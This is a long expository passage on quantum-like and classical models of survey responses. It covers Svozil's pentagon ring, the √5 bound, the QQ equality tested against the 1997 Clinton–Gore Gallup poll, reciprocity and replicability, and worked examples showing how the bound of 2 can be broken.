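Each question in the ring has three answers, so three dimensions are enough. The five shared answers each need a line, and neighbours in the ring have lines at right angles because they belong to the same question. Svozil also requires that two lines not be at right angles if their answers never appear in the same question.

An umbrella with five straight ribs has the right shape. Let the handle be the state vector, pointing straight up, and open the umbrella until each rib makes an angle φ with it. Going round the ring of questions, move 144° around the handle at each step, so that neighbouring answers lie on ribs that are two apart. The vectors are

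vⱼ = (cos φ, sin φ cos 144°j, sin φ sin 144°j), for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Two neighbouring vectors are at right angles if the products of their coordinates add up to zero, so we need cos² φ + sin² φ cos 144° = 0. Since cos 144° is about −0.809, cos² φ is about 0.809/1.809 = 0.447 (exactly 1/√5), and φ is about 48°.

| Shared answer | Questions | Direction around the handle | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
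| {1, 2, 3} | Defence, immigration | 0° | (0.669, 0.743, 0) |
| {6, 8, 10} | Immigration, healthcare | 144° | (0.669, −0.601, 0.437) |
| {3, 5, 9} | Healthcare, taxation | 288° | (0.669, 0.230, −0.707) |
| {2, 7, 8} | Taxation, education | 72° | (0.669, 0.230, 0.707) |
| {4, 5, 6} | Education, defence | 216° | (0.669, −0.601, −0.437) |

The numbers in curly brackets now only label the answers, because the model has no types. Each question's third answer gets the line at right angles to the lines for its two shared answers. On immigration, for example, {1, 2, 3} and {6, 8, 10} each have probability cos² φ = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, and the third answer has the remaining 0.106. All five shared answers have probability 1/√5, so the pentagon sum is S = 5/√5 = √5 ≈ 2.236, compared with at most 2 for fixed types.

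Each question on its own still has an ordinary set of probabilities, and the excess over 2 appears only in the total across the ring.

The model allows S to exceed 2 but does not predict that it will. If the five lines stay the same and the state vector is tilted away from the handle by an angle α, S = 2.236 cos² α + 1.382 sin² α, which falls below 2 once α passes about 32°. A respondent who has just given one of the shared answers has a state 48° from the handle, so her S would be 1.76. If respondents' states pointed equally in all directions, S would average 5/3. A survey that found S below 2 would therefore not refute the vector model, because the respondents' states might have been too far from the handle. To predict an S above 2, a researcher needs some reason to expect most respondents' states to be near the handle.

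### Why no vector model can exceed √5

Cabello (2018), in *The unspeakable why*, gives a short argument that neither a different arrangement of lines nor a space with more dimensions can produce a higher total. He imagines one experiment in Vienna and another in Stockholm, but the argument also works with two respondents who never meet.

Give both respondents the same state vector and number the shared answers 0 to 4 round the ring, so that neighbours exclude each other (0 and 4 are also neighbours). Now consider five joint results, with the first respondent's answer written first:

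(0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1), (4, 3).

The first respondent's answers go round the ring one step at a time, and the second's go two steps at a time. Any two of these results exclude each other. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 2) conflict for the first respondent, because 0 and 1 are neighbours. The results (0, 0) and (2, 4) conflict only for the second respondent, because 0 and 4 are neighbours.

In a vector model of the pair, each joint result has its own line in a larger space, and two of these lines are at right angles if the results conflict for either respondent. The five lines are therefore all at right angles to one another. The five probabilities are the squared lengths of the state's projections onto these lines, so by Pythagoras' theorem they cannot add up to more than 1.

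Moving the second respondent's answers one place round the ring gives another set of five results with the same property. Repeating this gives five sets in all, which together contain each of the 25 possible pairs of shared answers exactly once. The respondents are independent, so the probability of each pair is the product of two single probabilities, and the 25 products add up to S². Since each of the five sets contributes at most 1, S² is at most 5 and S is at most √5. This limit holds for any number of dimensions, and the umbrella model reaches it.

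Mathematicians call √5 the **Lovász number** of the pentagon, after László Lovász. Another set of answers can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line joining any two that exclude each other. Each dot is assigned a vector, with joined dots at right angles, and the Lovász number is the highest total probability that any such arrangement can give for any state. According to *The Exclusivity Principle and the Set of Quantum Correlations* (Amaral, 2014), this maximum is the solution of a semidefinite program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The designer of a different questionnaire can therefore compute its quantum-like limit before running the survey.

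Cabello's argument uses geometry only to establish that when every two results in a set exclude each other, their probabilities total at most 1. Amaral calls this the exclusivity principle. It goes beyond the rule that the probabilities of the answers to each question must add up to 1. Giving every shared answer a probability of one half satisfies that rule and makes S equal to 2.5. But each joint result for two independent respondents would then have probability one quarter, and five mutually exclusive joint results would total 1.25. A reliable survey value of S between 2.236 and 2.5 would thus count against this kind of vector model as well as against fixed types.

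### Unsharp answers and general instruments

So far, every answer has been a projection, which makes it "sharp", meaning that a respondent who has just said yes is certain to say yes if immediately asked again. A **POVM** (positive operator-valued measure) relaxes this by replacing the projections with operators that need only give probabilities between 0 and 1 and add up to the identity, the operator that leaves every vector unchanged.

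Suppose that respondents in the plane example give the wrong answer one time in ten. If P is the projection onto "yes to B" and I is the identity, the operator for a reported yes is 0.9P + 0.1(I − P). When B comes first, the probability of yes falls from 0.587 to 0.57. The usual rule for updating the state uses the operator's square root, which moves the state only part of the way towards "yes to B". A respondent who said yes would say yes again with probability 0.84. A POVM can thus represent carelessness or half-formed opinions, but it requires estimating at least one more number.

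In the plane example, a respondent who says yes to A and then yes to B ends up with her state at 60°, so she has only a 25% chance of saying yes if she is asked A again. Real respondents usually repeat their first answer. Building on *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Tull and Ozawa prove that neither projections nor POVMs with this update can combine order effects with answers that stay the same when questions are repeated.

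A general quantum **instrument** removes the restriction because, unlike a projection, it need not tie the state after an answer to the answer probabilities. In *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025) point out that instruments with identical answer probabilities can change the respondent's state in different ways. They recommend instruments whose answers are sharp and repeatable but whose state updates are not projections, which physicists rarely use. In an earlier model by Ozawa and Khrennikov, the projections for the two questions are compatible, and the order effect comes entirely from the state updates.

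Tull and Ozawa show that this model is equivalent to a deterministic classical one, so it does not need quantum theory. In the classical model, each respondent has an intended answer to A, an intended answer to B and one of three dispositions. After answering one question, respondents either keep their intended answer to the other, change it to match the answer they just gave, or change it to the opposite of that answer, depending on their disposition. They give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, yet the order of the questions can still matter. Instruments are more flexible than the projection model because they lack most of the constraints that made it testable.

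How S can exceed the √5 limit depends on how the researcher runs the survey. If each respondent gets only one question from the ring, her state afterwards is irrelevant, so an unusual update cannot raise S above the limit, but unsharp answers can. For example, a POVM that assigns half the identity to each shared answer describes people who toss a coin between a question's two shared answers and never choose the third. For them, S is 2.5 whatever their state. The fixed-type limit of 2 also fails if people with fixed types may toss coins. Both limits therefore assume that a shared answer reflects something stable enough that the respondent would give the same answer again.

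## Testing with two questions asked in both orders

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of Al Gore. Half of them got the question about Clinton first, and the other half got the question about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the share who said yes:

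| | As the first question | As the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points when each came first, but by only 3 points when each came second.

### What an order effect refutes

If the two halves of the sample contain the same mix of latent types, a partition model in which asking a question changes nothing cannot produce these figures. Each type has a fixed answer about Clinton, so his rating is the total share of the types who trust him, whether his question comes first or second.

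The model still cannot produce order effects if respondents answer partly at random. Suppose each type has a certain probability of saying yes to each question. To find the share of respondents who say yes to both, we multiply each type's share of the population by its two probabilities and add up the results. The total is the same whichever question comes first. Tull and Ozawa prove the general result for all the models they call Bayesian, in which answering a question does not change the respondent's state.

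The order effect refutes only this, because the first question can also produce it by directly influencing the answer to the second. Someone who has just called Gore honest, for example, may feel awkward about calling Clinton dishonest. Under Contextuality-by-Default, which allows for such influences before testing for contextuality, this poll shows no contextuality.

The joint answers contain more information than the separate ratings. Tull and Ozawa report how many respondents trusted both men, and Kang reports how many trusted only one. Subtracting these two numbers from the total number of respondents gives the number who trusted neither.

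| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both trustworthy | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Neither trustworthy | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Only one trustworthy | 22.1% | 22.5% |

These percentages cannot be based on the same set of respondents as the ratings above, presumably because they leave out people who had no opinion on one of the men. When the question about Gore came first, the share who trusted both men was 7 points higher and the share who trusted neither was almost 8 points lower. The share who gave different answers for the two men hardly changed.

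### The QQ equality

The standard vector model predicts this last result. Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer showed that if answers are modelled as projections, the answers to two yes-no questions must disagree equally often in both orders. They called this the QQ equality, for "quantum question".

The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the projection onto "yes to A" and Q the projection onto "yes to B". If I is the identity, the projections onto the two "no" answers are I − P and I − Q. When A comes first, two yeses take the state vector ψ to QPψ, and the squared length of this vector is the probability of that pair of answers. Since projecting twice onto the same subspace is the same as projecting once, the squared length equals the inner product of ψ with PQPψ. The probability of two noes follows in the same way from (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P). Adding the two operators gives the one for matching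 answers:

PQP + (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P) = I − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two answers match equally often in both orders and also disagree equally often. This equality holds for any state, any angle between the subspaces and any subspace dimensions. Because it holds for each respondent, it also holds on average across respondents who differ in all of these. A researcher can test it without estimating any parameters.

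The equality can fail under classical disturbance. For example, respondents might all start out favourable to both politicians. Answering the question about Clinton does not change their opinions, but answering the question about Gore reverses their opinions of both politicians. They all say yes to both questions if Clinton comes first, but yes to Gore and no to Clinton if Gore comes first. The disagreement rate is therefore 0% in the first order and 100% in the second. Tull and Ozawa use a deterministic model of this kind to show that a classical instrument can violate the equality.

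Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Busemeyer tested the prediction on 72 data sets in 2014 and, as Kang reports, found that it held closely. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, list the data sets as 66 national surveys by the Pew Research Center from 2001 to 2011, four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments. The median data set has 741 respondents.

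The collection has limited variety, because 41 of its 72 data sets use one of two pairs of questions. Of these, 26 asked whether people approved of the president's performance and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and 15 asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. At least seven data sets in the collection also show no order effect. These satisfy the equality trivially, since it only requires that one particular quantity not depend on the order.

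A single poll is also a weak test. With about 500 people in each half of the Gallup sample, the difference between the two disagreement rates has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Even if the equality were exactly true, sampling error would usually produce a larger gap than the one between 22.1% and 22.5%, and the poll could easily have missed a real difference of 4 points. The evidence for the equality is that it has held across many surveys. However, Fuyama and colleagues mention a violation in an experiment on how readers perceive literature, so no model with only projections can describe those readers.

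### Classical mechanisms that satisfy the equality

Wang and colleagues called their article *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*. Tull and Ozawa object that the equality alone does not indicate anything quantum, because any two questions without an order effect satisfy it. They accept that it is a real constraint when there is an order effect, and that the two together suggest projections. The remaining question is whether a plausible classical mechanism could produce both the order effect and the equality.

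Kang gives a very simple one. With probability r, the respondent repeats her first answer, whatever the second question is. Otherwise she answers the second question as if it had come first. Her two answers can differ only if she does not repeat herself. In that case they are independent, and they differ with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

where p and q are the probabilities of a yes to A and to B when each comes first. Neither this expression nor r depends on the order, so the equality holds exactly. But there is still an order effect. The rating of B in second place is rp + (1 − r)q, which lies between the two first-place ratings.

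For the Gallup poll, a value of r = 0.42 would move Clinton from 50% to 57.6% and Gore from 68% to 60.4%, both within a point of the observed ratings. It would also make 29% of respondents give two different answers, compared with the observed 22%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures have different bases. Even so, the mechanism is weak here because it treats the answers of people who do not repeat themselves as unrelated, whereas people who trust a president probably tend to trust his vice-president too.

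A mixed population removes this obstacle. Kang proves that if several groups each satisfy the equality, the combined population does too, provided the groups appear in the same proportions in both question orders. Democrats and Republicans could each follow the repetition mechanism with their own ratings of the two men. Answers across the whole sample would then be correlated for reasons unrelated to repetition.

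Wang and colleagues had already considered and rejected a repetition model, which predicts that the shift in a rating is proportional to the difference between the two first-place ratings. According to Kang, they found a correlation of only 0.04 between the shift and this difference. This is strong evidence against a single repetition rate for everybody. It is weaker evidence against a mixed population, because the overall shift then depends on the ratings of the groups that repeat themselves, which may differ from the overall ratings. Anyone who defends the mechanism this way ought to say in advance which groups those are, because otherwise the account could fit almost any pattern of shifts.

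Other classical accounts preceded Kang's. David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder argued that models built on ordinary probability can produce order effects that satisfy the equality. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explained the equality with their theory that people's reasoning follows probability theory but is disturbed by random noise. Wang and colleagues examined an anchoring model, in which the first answer is a starting point for the second. They found that this model satisfies the equality if and only if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

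The classical anchoring and repetition models satisfy the equality only if A influences the answer to B as strongly as B influences the answer to A. The projection model implies the equality without this added assumption. This favours the projection model, but not decisively, because a habit such as wanting to appear consistent might well work equally in both directions.

A survey can miss the difference even if the symmetry is imperfect. Suppose people repeat a yes more readily than a no. By Kang's formula, the two disagreement rates differ by the gap between the repetition rates multiplied by the gap between the first-place ratings. If the repetition rates are 10 points apart, the Gallup ratings give a difference of 0.10 × 0.18, or 1.8 points, which one poll would be unlikely to detect. If people instead repeated themselves 10 points more often in one question order than in the other, the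 disagreement rates would differ by about 5 points. The test is therefore much better at detecting an influence that depends on the order than one that depends on the answer.

### Reciprocity tests

The simplest vector models make a stricter prediction. If every answer is a single line, the probability of a yes to B after a yes to A is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lines. The angle is the same from either side, so a yes to A after a yes to B has the same probability. Physicists call this the law of reciprocity. For two yes-no questions in a plane, the lines for "no" are at right angles to the lines for "yes", so the same number applies to them as well:

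P(yes to B | yes to A) = P(yes to A | yes to B) = P(no to B | no to A) = P(no to A | no to B).

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these the Grand Reciprocity equations. Under them, a single free parameter determines all eight conditional probabilities. The equations imply the QQ equality, but the QQ equality does not imply them because it constrains only an average over yes and no.

The repetition mechanism generally violates the reciprocity equations. After a yes to A, the respondent switches to no with probability (1 − r)(1 − q), and after a no, the respondent switches to yes with probability (1 − r)q. These probabilities are equal only if q is one half. Testing reciprocity can therefore distinguish this mechanism from a vector model in the plane when testing the QQ equality cannot.

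Boyer-Kassem and colleagues applied the equations to the same 72 data sets. For each, they compared the four conditional frequencies in pairs, which gives six comparisons, and corrected the significance level for multiple testing. At least one comparison failed in 65 of the data sets, so the simplest vector model was wrong for them. The median number of failures was four, and the Clinton–Gore poll failed five. The seven data sets that passed every comparison had no detectable order effect, so a partition model in which asking changes nothing could explain them without the vector model.

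The same researchers also looked at an experiment on ambiguous figures by Elio Conte and colleagues, who had proposed a model with only one-dimensional answers. The model failed one of the six comparisons. This is weak evidence because only 52 participants answered in one order and 64 in the other, although the direction is the same.

The failures do not count against vector models in general. Wang and Busemeyer had always allowed an answer to be a plane or a larger subspace, and then reciprocity need not hold, though the QQ equality still does. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations hold for a population whose members have different angles between the questions, but their argument has a gap. They average every person's conditional probabilities with equal weight, whereas a survey can measure how often a yes follows a yes only among people who said yes to the first question.

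Suppose, as an extreme example, that half the population always gives matching answers to A and B, and 90% of this half say yes to A. The other half always gives opposite answers, and 10% of them say yes to A. Each person satisfies the equations, with an angle of 0° in the first half and 90° in the second. But among everyone who says yes to A, 90% also say yes to B, while among everyone who says no to A, only 10% also say no to B. The failed tests therefore rule out a single angle shared by everybody, but not a mixture of angles. The quantum-like modeller can use the same defence as the classical modeller, but has the same obligation to say in advance how the groups differ.

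Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also ask modellers who add dimensions to say what those dimensions represent, quoting Pothos and Busemeyer's remark that "Dimensionality is not a free parameter". In physics, a theoretical reason such as a symmetry usually explains why one result corresponds to several dimensions, and an experimenter can often separate them, for example with a magnetic field. The equivalent in a survey would be a set of more elementary questions, with each answer corresponding to a single dimension. Reciprocity would have to hold for those questions, so if quantum-like modellers could identify them, they could use the equations to test the larger models too.

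### Asking the first question again

A different problem appears when an interviewer adds a third question, for example by asking about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. Most people would presumably repeat their first answer about Clinton. **Response replicability** is the condition that people always repeat their answer to a question, whether it is asked again immediately (A, A) or after another question (A, B, A). The same must hold with A and B exchanged.

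Fuyama and colleagues consider it important to find replicability and order effects together because this would show that order effects are not caused by poor memory or irrationality. People who can reliably repeat their answers would still answer differently when the questions were asked in a different order.

Projections cannot produce both an order effect and certainty that a respondent will repeat her answer to A after answering B. When she says yes to A, the model projects her state ψ onto the subspace for that answer. When she then answers B, it projects the state onto the subspace for her answer to B. If P and Q are these two projections, the result is QPψ. To be certain of saying yes to A again, she must still be in the subspace for "yes to A", so PQPψ = QPψ. If this holds for every state, then PQP = QP. Taking the adjoint of both sides reverses the order of the projections, which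 gives PQP = PQ. Therefore QP = PQ, so the two questions have a common set of axes and the order effect disappears.

Tull and Ozawa show that even if the model satisfies replicability only in a particular state, the questions must commute in that state, which removes the order effect there. POVMs fail even when the same question is immediately repeated, because a respondent may change an unsharp answer. Guaranteeing the same answer requires the operators to be projections, and the previous argument then applies.

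The conflict can be large. In a plane model whose two answers disagree 22% of the time, as in the Gallup poll, the chance of repeating the first answer after the other question is 0.78² + 0.22², or about 0.66. So in this model, about a third of respondents would change their answer about Clinton after a single question about Gore. A model with more dimensions could reduce that share, but not to zero while the order effect remains.

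It is much less certain that people satisfy replicability than the theoretical discussion might suggest. In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) concede that there is very little evidence even for the common assumption that everyone repeats their answer when asked the same question twice in a row. Busemeyer and Wang ran an experiment that asked participants question A, then B, then A again. Some participants changed their answer to A and others repeated it. Busemeyer and Wang concluded that replicability fails, which would remove the objection to projections. Fuyama and colleagues describe this experiment as the only one so far on the question and report a heated dispute about how to interpret it.

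Some people can be expected to change their answers even without an intervening question, because they are careless or have reconsidered. To attribute changes to the intervening question, a researcher would need to know how often this happens. The angles that fit the projection model to the order effect also determine how many answers should change, so finding some changes is not enough to support the model.

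### Models with memory

Ozawa and Khrennikov's instrument model was the first to combine order effects, the QQ equality and replicability. In the model, after answering the first question, some respondents keep the answer they intended to give to the second, some make it match their first answer, and some make it the opposite of their first answer.

A respondent with the contrary disposition who intends to say no to both questions says no to whichever comes first, then changes her intended answer to the other and says yes. The order changes her answer to each question, but her two answers disagree either way. The answers of respondents who match them never disagree, and the answers of those who keep their intended answers disagree only if they differed from the start. The disagreement rate is therefore the same in both orders for any mix of respondents. If the interviewer asks A, then B,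 then A again, the contrary respondent repeats her no to A because her intended answers already differ.

Each respondent has an intended yes-or-no answer to each of the two questions and one of three dispositions, which gives twelve kinds of respondent. Ozawa and Khrennikov found proportions of the twelve kinds that fit the Clinton–Gore poll with an error of 0.75%. The fit cannot be exact, because the disagreement rate in the model is the same for both question orders, while the observed rates differ slightly.

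Busemeyer preferred to keep the incompatible questions and add a record of past answers. In his model, respondents form their first answers to A and B by projection, which preserves the original explanation of order effects and the QQ equality. When A is asked again, a "judgment based" respondent evaluates it afresh and may give a different answer. A "memory based" respondent recalls her first answer and repeats it, so she is in effect answering a different question from the one the interviewer asked.

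Busemeyer and colleagues propose a third model that combines features of these two. It has a two-dimensional belief space, with different axes for A and B, and a memory with a slot for each question. Each slot holds "no", "yes" or "not yet asked". The first time a respondent is asked a question, she answers from her beliefs and stores the answer. If she is asked again, she repeats the stored answer. These rules apply each time a question is asked, so the model gives probabilities for a sequence of any length. If a later question disturbs a respondent's beliefs, she can remember agreeing with a statement that they no longer support.

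In the third model and in Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, everybody repeats the earlier answer. Only the version with two kinds of respondent allows for the mixture of repeated and changed answers that Busemeyer and Wang observed, because the share of each kind is adjustable.

A further difficulty with the third model is that it cannot fit the data that motivated it without a larger belief space or respondents with different axes. Its belief space has only two dimensions, so each answer to A or B is a single line, and the memory has no effect until a question is repeated. If everyone has the same axes, the first two answers must therefore satisfy the reciprocity equations. The Clinton–Gore poll and most of the other data sets do not satisfy them.

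These models also differ on the respondent's state before the survey. In Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, each respondent already has definite answers to both questions, so the proportions they estimate include a joint distribution of opinions before the survey. The other two models have no such distribution. The answers to A and B in the two orders cannot show which view is right, because both kinds of model can produce an order effect that satisfies the QQ equality.

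### A classical model for any sequence

Tull and Ozawa's theorem shows that longer sequences of questions cannot exclude classical models on their own, provided that the frequencies of the earlier answers do not depend on which questions come later. Tull and Ozawa call this condition no-signalling from the future. It should hold if respondents do not know what is coming, but might fail if they can read ahead on a printed form. With only the two sequences A, B and B, A, it holds automatically, because only one question can follow each opening question.

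The construction uses a respondent whose hidden state is a complete record of the questions and answers so far. She gives each answer to the next question with the frequency observed among people who had the same record, so she reproduces all the data. Tull and Ozawa also have a version for data that satisfy replicability, in which she always repeats her earlier answers.

Two yes-no questions need only three states: "not yet asked", "last answer yes" and "last answer no". The vector model with lines 60° apart and a state at 20° provides a convenient test, because its predictions are exactly the kind of data that a classical model might seem unable to match. The classical respondent follows this table:

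| Current state | Probability of yes to A | Probability of yes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet asked | 0.883 | 0.587 |
| Last answer yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last answer no | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If A comes first, she says yes with probability 0.883 and moves to the state "last answer yes", where she says yes to B with probability 0.25. The probability of two yeses is therefore 0.221, as in the vector model, and the other seven figures also match. The three-state model of the face experiment worked the same way, but only for one order.

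The table can fit any data from two yes-no questions asked in both orders, including data that violate the QQ equality. It has six adjustable probabilities, and such a survey produces six independent proportions. The construction therefore proves that classical models are possible but does not explain why the equality so often holds. Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, which also has a classical form, does explain it with twelve kinds of respondent, if each person has the same disposition whichever question comes first.

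A defender of quantum-like models can argue for comparing models of similar simplicity. If a classical question may only reveal the respondent's state, and a quantum-like question may only project it, order effects favour the quantum-like model. Tull and Ozawa grant that most of the literature has compared models restricted in this way, and that such models are easier to test. But the restriction also makes replicability and order effects incompatible. Anyone who lifts it to account for memory has to lift it for classical models too, and classical models can then fit everything.

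Tull and Ozawa conclude that a strict test needs joint decisions, in which a respondent answers two questions together and the researcher varies the pairs. Even then, a classical model can reproduce any set of results with consistent marginals if it lets the answer to one question depend on which question it was paired with. The test excludes classical models only if we assume that each answer comes from a separate part of the respondent's mental state, which the other question does not affect.

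## Testing with five questions in a ring

Svozil's proposed survey gives each respondent only one question from the ring of five, chosen at random, to avoid order effects. The researcher then adds the frequencies of the five shared answers to get the pentagon sum, S, and compares S with 2, the highest value that fixed types allow.

In the policy version, a "question" is a block of items about one issue, such as immigration, and the researcher classifies each respondent as supportive, moderate or opposed based on their replies. Each shared answer belongs to two questions, so the survey produces two estimates of its frequency from separate groups of people. Svozil does not say how to combine them. The obvious choice is to average them, which makes S the sum of five averages.

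Svozil writes that a total above 2 would count against a classical partition model and in favour of a quantum-like one. His April 2026 paper leaves the survey to future work, and nobody appears to have published one since.

### Rings of other sizes

Researchers have tested people with rings of other sizes. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015), by Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala, covers rings of two, three and four, where a ring of two is a pair of questions asked in both orders. *Testing Contextuality in Cyclic Psychophysical Systems of High Ranks* (2016), by Zhang and Dzhafarov, analyses rings of four, six and eight from experiments in which people reproduced dots, circles and flower shapes on a screen. The design varied two features of each figure, which yields only even rings. The six experiments in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision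 Making* (2018), by Basieva and colleagues, had three or four contexts, as did all eight behavioural data sets that Shavit recomputed in *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026). Kim exceeds the limit of 2 on a ring of five, but uses a mathematical model of a learning device and no human data.

Five is the smallest ring of this kind in which the vector model and fixed types have different limits on the total probability of the shared answers, so results from smaller rings cannot replace it. In a ring of three, every shared answer excludes the other two. Cabello points out that if we only require each pair to total at most 1, all three can have a probability of one half, for a total of 1.5. But a vector model puts three mutually exclusive answers at right angles, so their total is at most 1, the same limit as for fixed types. In a ring of four, fixed types can already reach 2, the highest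 total possible when each pair of neighbouring answers totals at most 1. The experiments with three or four contexts used a different inequality, which applies to pairs of two-way answers.

### What each value of S would exclude

| Value of S | Fixed types | Vector model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Can fit | Can fit |
| Above 2, up to √5 (about 2.236) | Cannot fit | Can fit |
| Above √5, up to 2.5 | Cannot fit | Cannot fit |

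S cannot exceed 2.5, because the two shared answers in a question total at most 100%.

If each shared answer is equally frequent in both its questions and S is 2 or less, some mixture of fixed types fits the results. Shavit cites a general theorem by Araújo and colleagues, which lists the inequalities that a ring of yes-no questions satisfies exactly when a joint distribution exists. When neighbouring answers exclude each other, S ≤ 2 is the only one that can fail. A vector model can also fit the same results, since it can reproduce any partition model.

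A vector model may not fit even when S is between 2 and √5. For example, S is 2.2 if four of the shared answers each have a frequency of 50% and the fifth has 20%. If the answers are numbered round the ring so that the rare one is 5, answers 1 and 2 together have probability 1, so the state vector is the sum of its projections onto them. The same is true of answers 2 and 3, and of answers 3 and 4. The first two sums share the projection onto 2, so the projections onto 1 and 3 must be equal. The state vector is therefore also the sum of its projections onto 1 and 4. Answer 5 is at right angles to both, so the model gives it a probability of zero, not 20%. Mixing respondents with different states does not help, because the argument applies to each of them. A researcher who finds S = 2.2 should check the five frequencies before concluding that a vector model can explain them.

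### The consumer who will not say no twice

S reaches 2.5 if nobody gives an unshared answer, for example when every shared answer has probability one half. Svozil credits this assignment to Wright and to an earlier paper by Gerelle, Greechie and Miller. He calls it "exotic" because no mixture of fixed types can produce it.

Wright suggested how a person might behave this way, in a passage that Svozil quotes. An interviewer asks a consumer about two products. The consumer has no strong opinions, so he is equally likely to say yes or no to the first. But he is "embarrassed about saying no", so if he says no to the first, he always says yes to the second.

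He fits into the ring if there are five products and each context consists of two neighbours. The shared answers are "yes" to each product, and the unshared answer is "no" to both. Neighbouring shared answers exclude each other, so he must also say no to the second product if he said yes to the first. The quoted passage does not state this rule. He then says yes to exactly one product in every pair. Each product gets a yes half the time, so S is 2.5.

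In a survey that asks each respondent one question, his equivalent is someone who avoids the third answer out of embarrassment and tosses a coin to choose between the two shared answers.

Svozil discusses the same pattern in his clinical scenario, where three diagnostic instruments form a ring. He writes that if the frequencies came close to one half, the diagnosis might be partly creating the category it seems to reveal, or clinicians might instead have broken the rule of one instrument per session. The embarrassed consumer suggests another possibility, that people without a settled answer avoid one of the options.

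### The 20% rule

S depends only on how often people give the unshared answers. If U is the sum of the frequencies of the five unshared answers, the shared answers in all five questions total 5 − U. This total counts each shared answer twice, once for each of its questions, so

S = (5 − U)/2.

S therefore exceeds 2 exactly when U is less than 1, that is, when the unshared answers average less than 20% per question. S exceeds √5 when they average less than about 10.6%.

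Many ordinary questions meet the first condition. In the Ipsos poll on national service, 17% of one group and 18% of the other gave neither of the two main answers. If a researcher placed five unrelated questions in a ring, each with 17.5% of answers in the middle, and declared their main answers to be shared, S would be (5 − 0.875)/2, or about 2.06. Removing the middle option would raise S to 2.5.

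In Svozil's policy survey, the unshared answer is always the moderate cluster. The researcher decides how mixed someone's replies must be to count as moderate, so a narrower definition would raise S without any change in what respondents think.

An invented example shows why fixed types cannot give a total above 2 when each shared answer really is the same answer in both questions. A college runs five evening classes, each meeting two evenings a week.

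| Class | Evenings |
|---|---|
| Art | Monday and Tuesday |
| Baking | Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Chess | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Dance | Thursday and Friday |
| English | Friday and Monday |

The survey asks each student what she does on one evening, chosen at random. On Tuesday, for example, the possible answers are art, baking and a free evening. Every class takes up two evenings, so a student who attends every session of her classes must have at least one of the five evenings free. On average, therefore, at least 20% of evenings are free, and S, which here is the average number of classes per student, is at most 2.

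If the survey finds that fewer than 20% of evenings are free, the most likely explanation is that some students attend a class on one of its evenings but not the other. "Art" on Monday and "art" on Tuesday would then refer to different groups of students, so the limit would not apply.

Few such students would be needed. One who attends all of art and chess, and also goes to dance on Fridays, has no free evening and adds the equivalent of 2.5 full classes to S. If a fifth of the students have a timetable like hers and the rest take two full classes, S is 2.1. Each class could still be equally full on both its evenings, provided that as many students skip the first session as the second. On average, only 4% of students would attend a given class on just one of its evenings.

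The same calculation applies to any ring. If respondents' answers are fixed, S can exceed 2 by at most half the proportion of respondents who would give some shared answer to one of the two questions that include it but not to the other. Kim likewise calculates how far a classical description of a ring of five has to relax the assumption that shared events are the same.

### Choosing between neighbouring dishes

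Preferences can break the limit even more easily than timetables. A hypothetical canteen serves lasagne, curry, pie, salad and risotto. It prints five menus, each offering two neighbouring dishes from the list, with risotto and lasagne also counting as neighbours. Every customer has a fixed ranking of the five dishes, and all 120 possible rankings are equally common. Each customer gets one menu at random and takes the dish she ranks higher. She may take neither, but nobody does.

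Half the customers rank curry above lasagne and half rank it above pie, so half of those offered curry take it, whichever menu they have. The same is true of the other four dishes. Nobody takes two dishes from one menu, so neighbouring answers exclude each other, as the ring requires. If each dish counts as a shared answer, S is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. This is above the limits for both fixed types and vectors, even though every customer's preferences are fixed.

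The mistake is to treat "curry" as the same answer on both menus. Choosing curry from the first menu means ranking it above lasagne, while choosing it from the second means ranking it above pie. Each is true of 60 rankings, but only 40 rankings put curry above both. So a third of the customers who would choose curry from one menu would reject it on the other. Choosing a dish is a different event on each menu, so the canteen has ten separate answers, none shared between menus, and neither limit applies.

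The mistake is hard to notice when the answers are equally frequent. If every customer ranked the dishes in the order of the list, nobody would choose curry over lasagne and everybody would choose it over pie, so the researcher would immediately see that the two answers differed. When all rankings are equally common, these differences cancel out. In the same way, "At-risk" could be equally frequent on the written test and in the interview but apply to different applicants.

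Shavit proves a similar result for three items that people compare in pairs. The test subtracts direct influences and treats each choice as two answers, one item winning and the other losing. If all six rankings are equally common, the contextuality score reaches its maximum. Apart from borderline cases, the score is positive exactly when some mixture of fixed rankings can explain the choices, so a researcher who used this test to look for people without fixed preferences would pick out the wrong ones.

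Shavit's remedy is to have people judge each item against a fixed outside standard instead of against the other item in the pair. A mixture of fixed rankings then cannot produce a positive score, even if people sometimes answer wrongly at random, as long as their error rates don't depend on the pairing. The proof also covers any other hidden state that leads to the same judgement of an item in every pairing. But respondents may ignore the standard and compare the two items anyway, and Shavit concedes that researchers could not tell this from the scores.

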